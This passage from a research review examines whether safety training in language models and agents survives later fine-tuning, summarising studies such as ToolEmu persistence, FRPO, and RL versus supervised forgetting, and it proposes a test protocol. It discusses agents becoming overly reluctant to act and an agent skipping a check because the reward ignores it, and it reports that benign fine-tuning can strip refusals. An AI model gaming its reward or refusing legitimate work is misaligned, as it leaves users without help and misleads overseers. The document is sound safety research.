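*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether safer behaviour survives later training for helpfulness. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model imitates the agent's tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for as much free space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it shouldn't delete important files.

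Plaut trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first for safety and then for helpfulness, using DPO with LoRA adapters. The training data came from 27 models that each attempted every task, and Plaut paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2. Each run trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half. One model graded the training data, and a different model gave the final grades.

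Plaut measured how much of the safety gain remained with this formula:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A smaller β in DPO allows each training stage to change the model more.

| Model | Persistence, β = 0.05 | Persistence, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
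| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 14B | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The 84% figure is a share of the difference between two safety scores, so it doesn't mean that the agents avoided 84% of accidents. The figure above 100% is probably noise.

When Plaut reversed the order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained at the lower β and 4% at the higher one. A second round of this training can therefore overwrite the first, although Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The study covers only one benchmark and one training method, and the later training was a single pass through one set of pairs.

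Some of what survived later training may have been general caution. Across all the trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated (R² = 0.77), and even training on both together didn't produce an agent that clearly improved on both. ToolEmu doesn't pair each risky task with a similar harmless one, so its scores can't distinguish an agent that learned which actions are dangerous from one that became reluctant to act.

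### Safety training that did not last

Chat models can lose their safety training much faster. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models then gave unsafe answers as much as 85.7% of the time, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, so removing a few bad examples would not have solved the problem.

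Guo and colleagues then examined how one model computed the first word of its reply to a harmful request. After the harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. This resembles the example with a and b, in which the lesson remains but no longer determines the action. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting each reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without any training. The fine-tuning did not destroy the safety training in these models, but a user would still have received the harmful answer.

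Adapters reduced the early damage but gave less protection as the fine-tuning data grew. Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and that the much larger pretraining data pull the model back to its earlier behaviour.

Guo and colleagues' result probably differs from Plaut's for several reasons. They measured refusals, and training on examples in which the model always complies directly discourages refusing. Plaut's agents mostly had to handle legitimate requests carefully. An agent that asks a sensible question can still score 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, so later training does less to discourage the habit. Plaut also suspects that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in such tasks.

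The studies also used different methods for the later training. Guo and colleagues used supervised examples, while Plaut used DPO, which penalizes movement away from the safety-trained model. Plaut argues that this penalty can't explain why the safety training persisted, because the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models a lot. The tasks, training method and measure all differ, so we can't tell which difference matters most. ToolEmu is closer to the September accident, but a deployed coding model is also likely to receive the kind of supervised training that did so much damage in chat models.

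### Preparing a model for later training

Rehearsal and elastic weight consolidation help only if whoever does the later training uses them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to prepare the model before later training. The method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), optimizes for a policy whose reward would stay high even after the most harmful change within a set average KL divergence.

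The most harmful change makes the model's own worst responses more likely, in proportion to e^(−r/c), where r is a response's reward and c is a constant. Preparing for that change is equivalent to maximising, for each prompt,

−c ln E[e^(−r/c)]

instead of the average reward E[r]. A smaller c gives low rewards more influence. Suppose one policy earns 1 in 99% of its responses and 0 in the rest, and another always earns 0.9. The first has the higher average, but with c = 0.2 it scores 0.82 and the second scores 0.90.

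Sabbaghi and colleagues tested FRPO on both safety and mathematics. In the mathematics test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with either GRPO or FRPO, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples:

| Mathematics accuracy | GRPO | FRPO, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before mathematics training | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| After mathematics training | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| After coding training | 42.3% | 64.5% |

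Both models scored about 62% on a coding test, so the FRPO model did not retain more mathematics by learning less about code. It kept about half of the gain from the mathematics training, while the GRPO model ended up worse than before that training. The table shows the best of seven settings of c, whose scores ranged from 44.5% to 64.5%, but a rule based on the spread of the rewards also suggested c = 2.

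In the safety experiments, the researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models on 1,000 harmful prompts, plus 1,000 harmless ones to prevent needless refusals. After further training on general instructions or school mathematics, the FRPO models still refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. FRPO slowed the loss of refusals but did not stop it, especially in Mistral.

The method depends on bad responses appearing during the first training. If a model makes a ruinous mistake once in 100,000 responses to a prompt, the mistake lowers the FRPO score by only about 0.0003 with c = 0.2, which is about 30 times its effect on the average reward. But the groups of eight responses that Sabbaghi and colleagues used would almost never contain the mistake, so a developer would first have to make it common in simulation. The protection also covers only an average amount of change, so it allows a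 large change in one rare situation.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of later training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) taught models new tasks using either supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct answers or GRPO, then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

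| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
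| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The main reason seems to be that GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on responses the current model has just written. It makes some of the model's existing behaviour more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate somebody else's answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that training on even fully correct answers can cause forgetting, because the model also learns their style.

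Chen, Razin and colleagues tested other explanations. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm also caused little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but using only answers from the original model was not enough to achieve this.

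Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting fairly well in language models (R² = 0.71). In a small image-labelling problem, they could calculate which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training data matters more than the algorithm. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship (correlation of 0.52).

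Reinforcement learning has disadvantages too. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), it preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal structure but learned the new task more slowly. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, it also caused forgetting when the new task was very different from what the model already did. Supervised fine-tuning does less damage when the teacher resembles the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on a Qwen model's answers caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

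Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) looked specifically at safety in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. The rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, but rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is not well matched, because the two supervised models came from other research groups and had different training data.

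The average for reinforcement learning also hides a difference between safer and less safe models. On a set of 1,000 harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's harmful response rate fell from 62.6% to 52.6% in one trained version and 38.0% in another. The rate for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was safer to begin with, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, though this was still much lower than the 27.5% and 50.3% of the supervised versions.

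On-policy training is probably the safer choice for a lesson about links, but it doesn't guarantee that the lesson will survive. If the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests, an agent that skips the check gets the same reward as one that performs it. If the reward also favours short solutions, the agent that skips the check gets more.

### How to test one lesson

All of these studies average over many prompts or tasks, so a model could forget one rare lesson with almost no effect on its score. A direct test of durability would follow a single lesson:

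1. Train one copy of a model on the lesson from a single failure, and keep another copy without it.
2. Test both copies on the original failure, new variants and harmless near-matches, restoring the disk before each attempt.
3. Give both copies the same long course of further training, with many ordinary deletions but no example of the failure.
4. Repeat the tests at several points during that training.
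5. Repeat the whole experiment with other failures.

The copy without the lesson is necessary because later training may make the agent more or less careful regardless of the lesson. Suppose the copy without the lesson at first fails on 90% of the variants and the copy with it fails on 10%. After later training, the rates are 80% and 40%. The advantage has shrunk from 80 points to 40, so half of the lesson's effect has survived.

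About 60 trials per copy at each point, with varied folder layouts, would detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 30% about four times in five. More trials can't replace the last step, because the lesson from one failure may be unusually likely or unlikely to survive later training.

Testing the three kinds of task separately would show how a lesson had changed. If the agent still avoids the original failure but makes the mistake in new variants, it has probably memorized the example. If it avoids both but also refuses the harmless near-matches, the lesson has become too broad. The same experiment could compare rehearsal, elastic weight consolidation, a KL limit and FRPO by adding a copy of the agent for each method.

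When a lesson seems to be lost, the tester could also count how many examples it takes to restore it. If a few are enough, as Guo and colleagues found when they restored refusals, a developer could add a short refresher after every update and repeat the tests before releasing the model.
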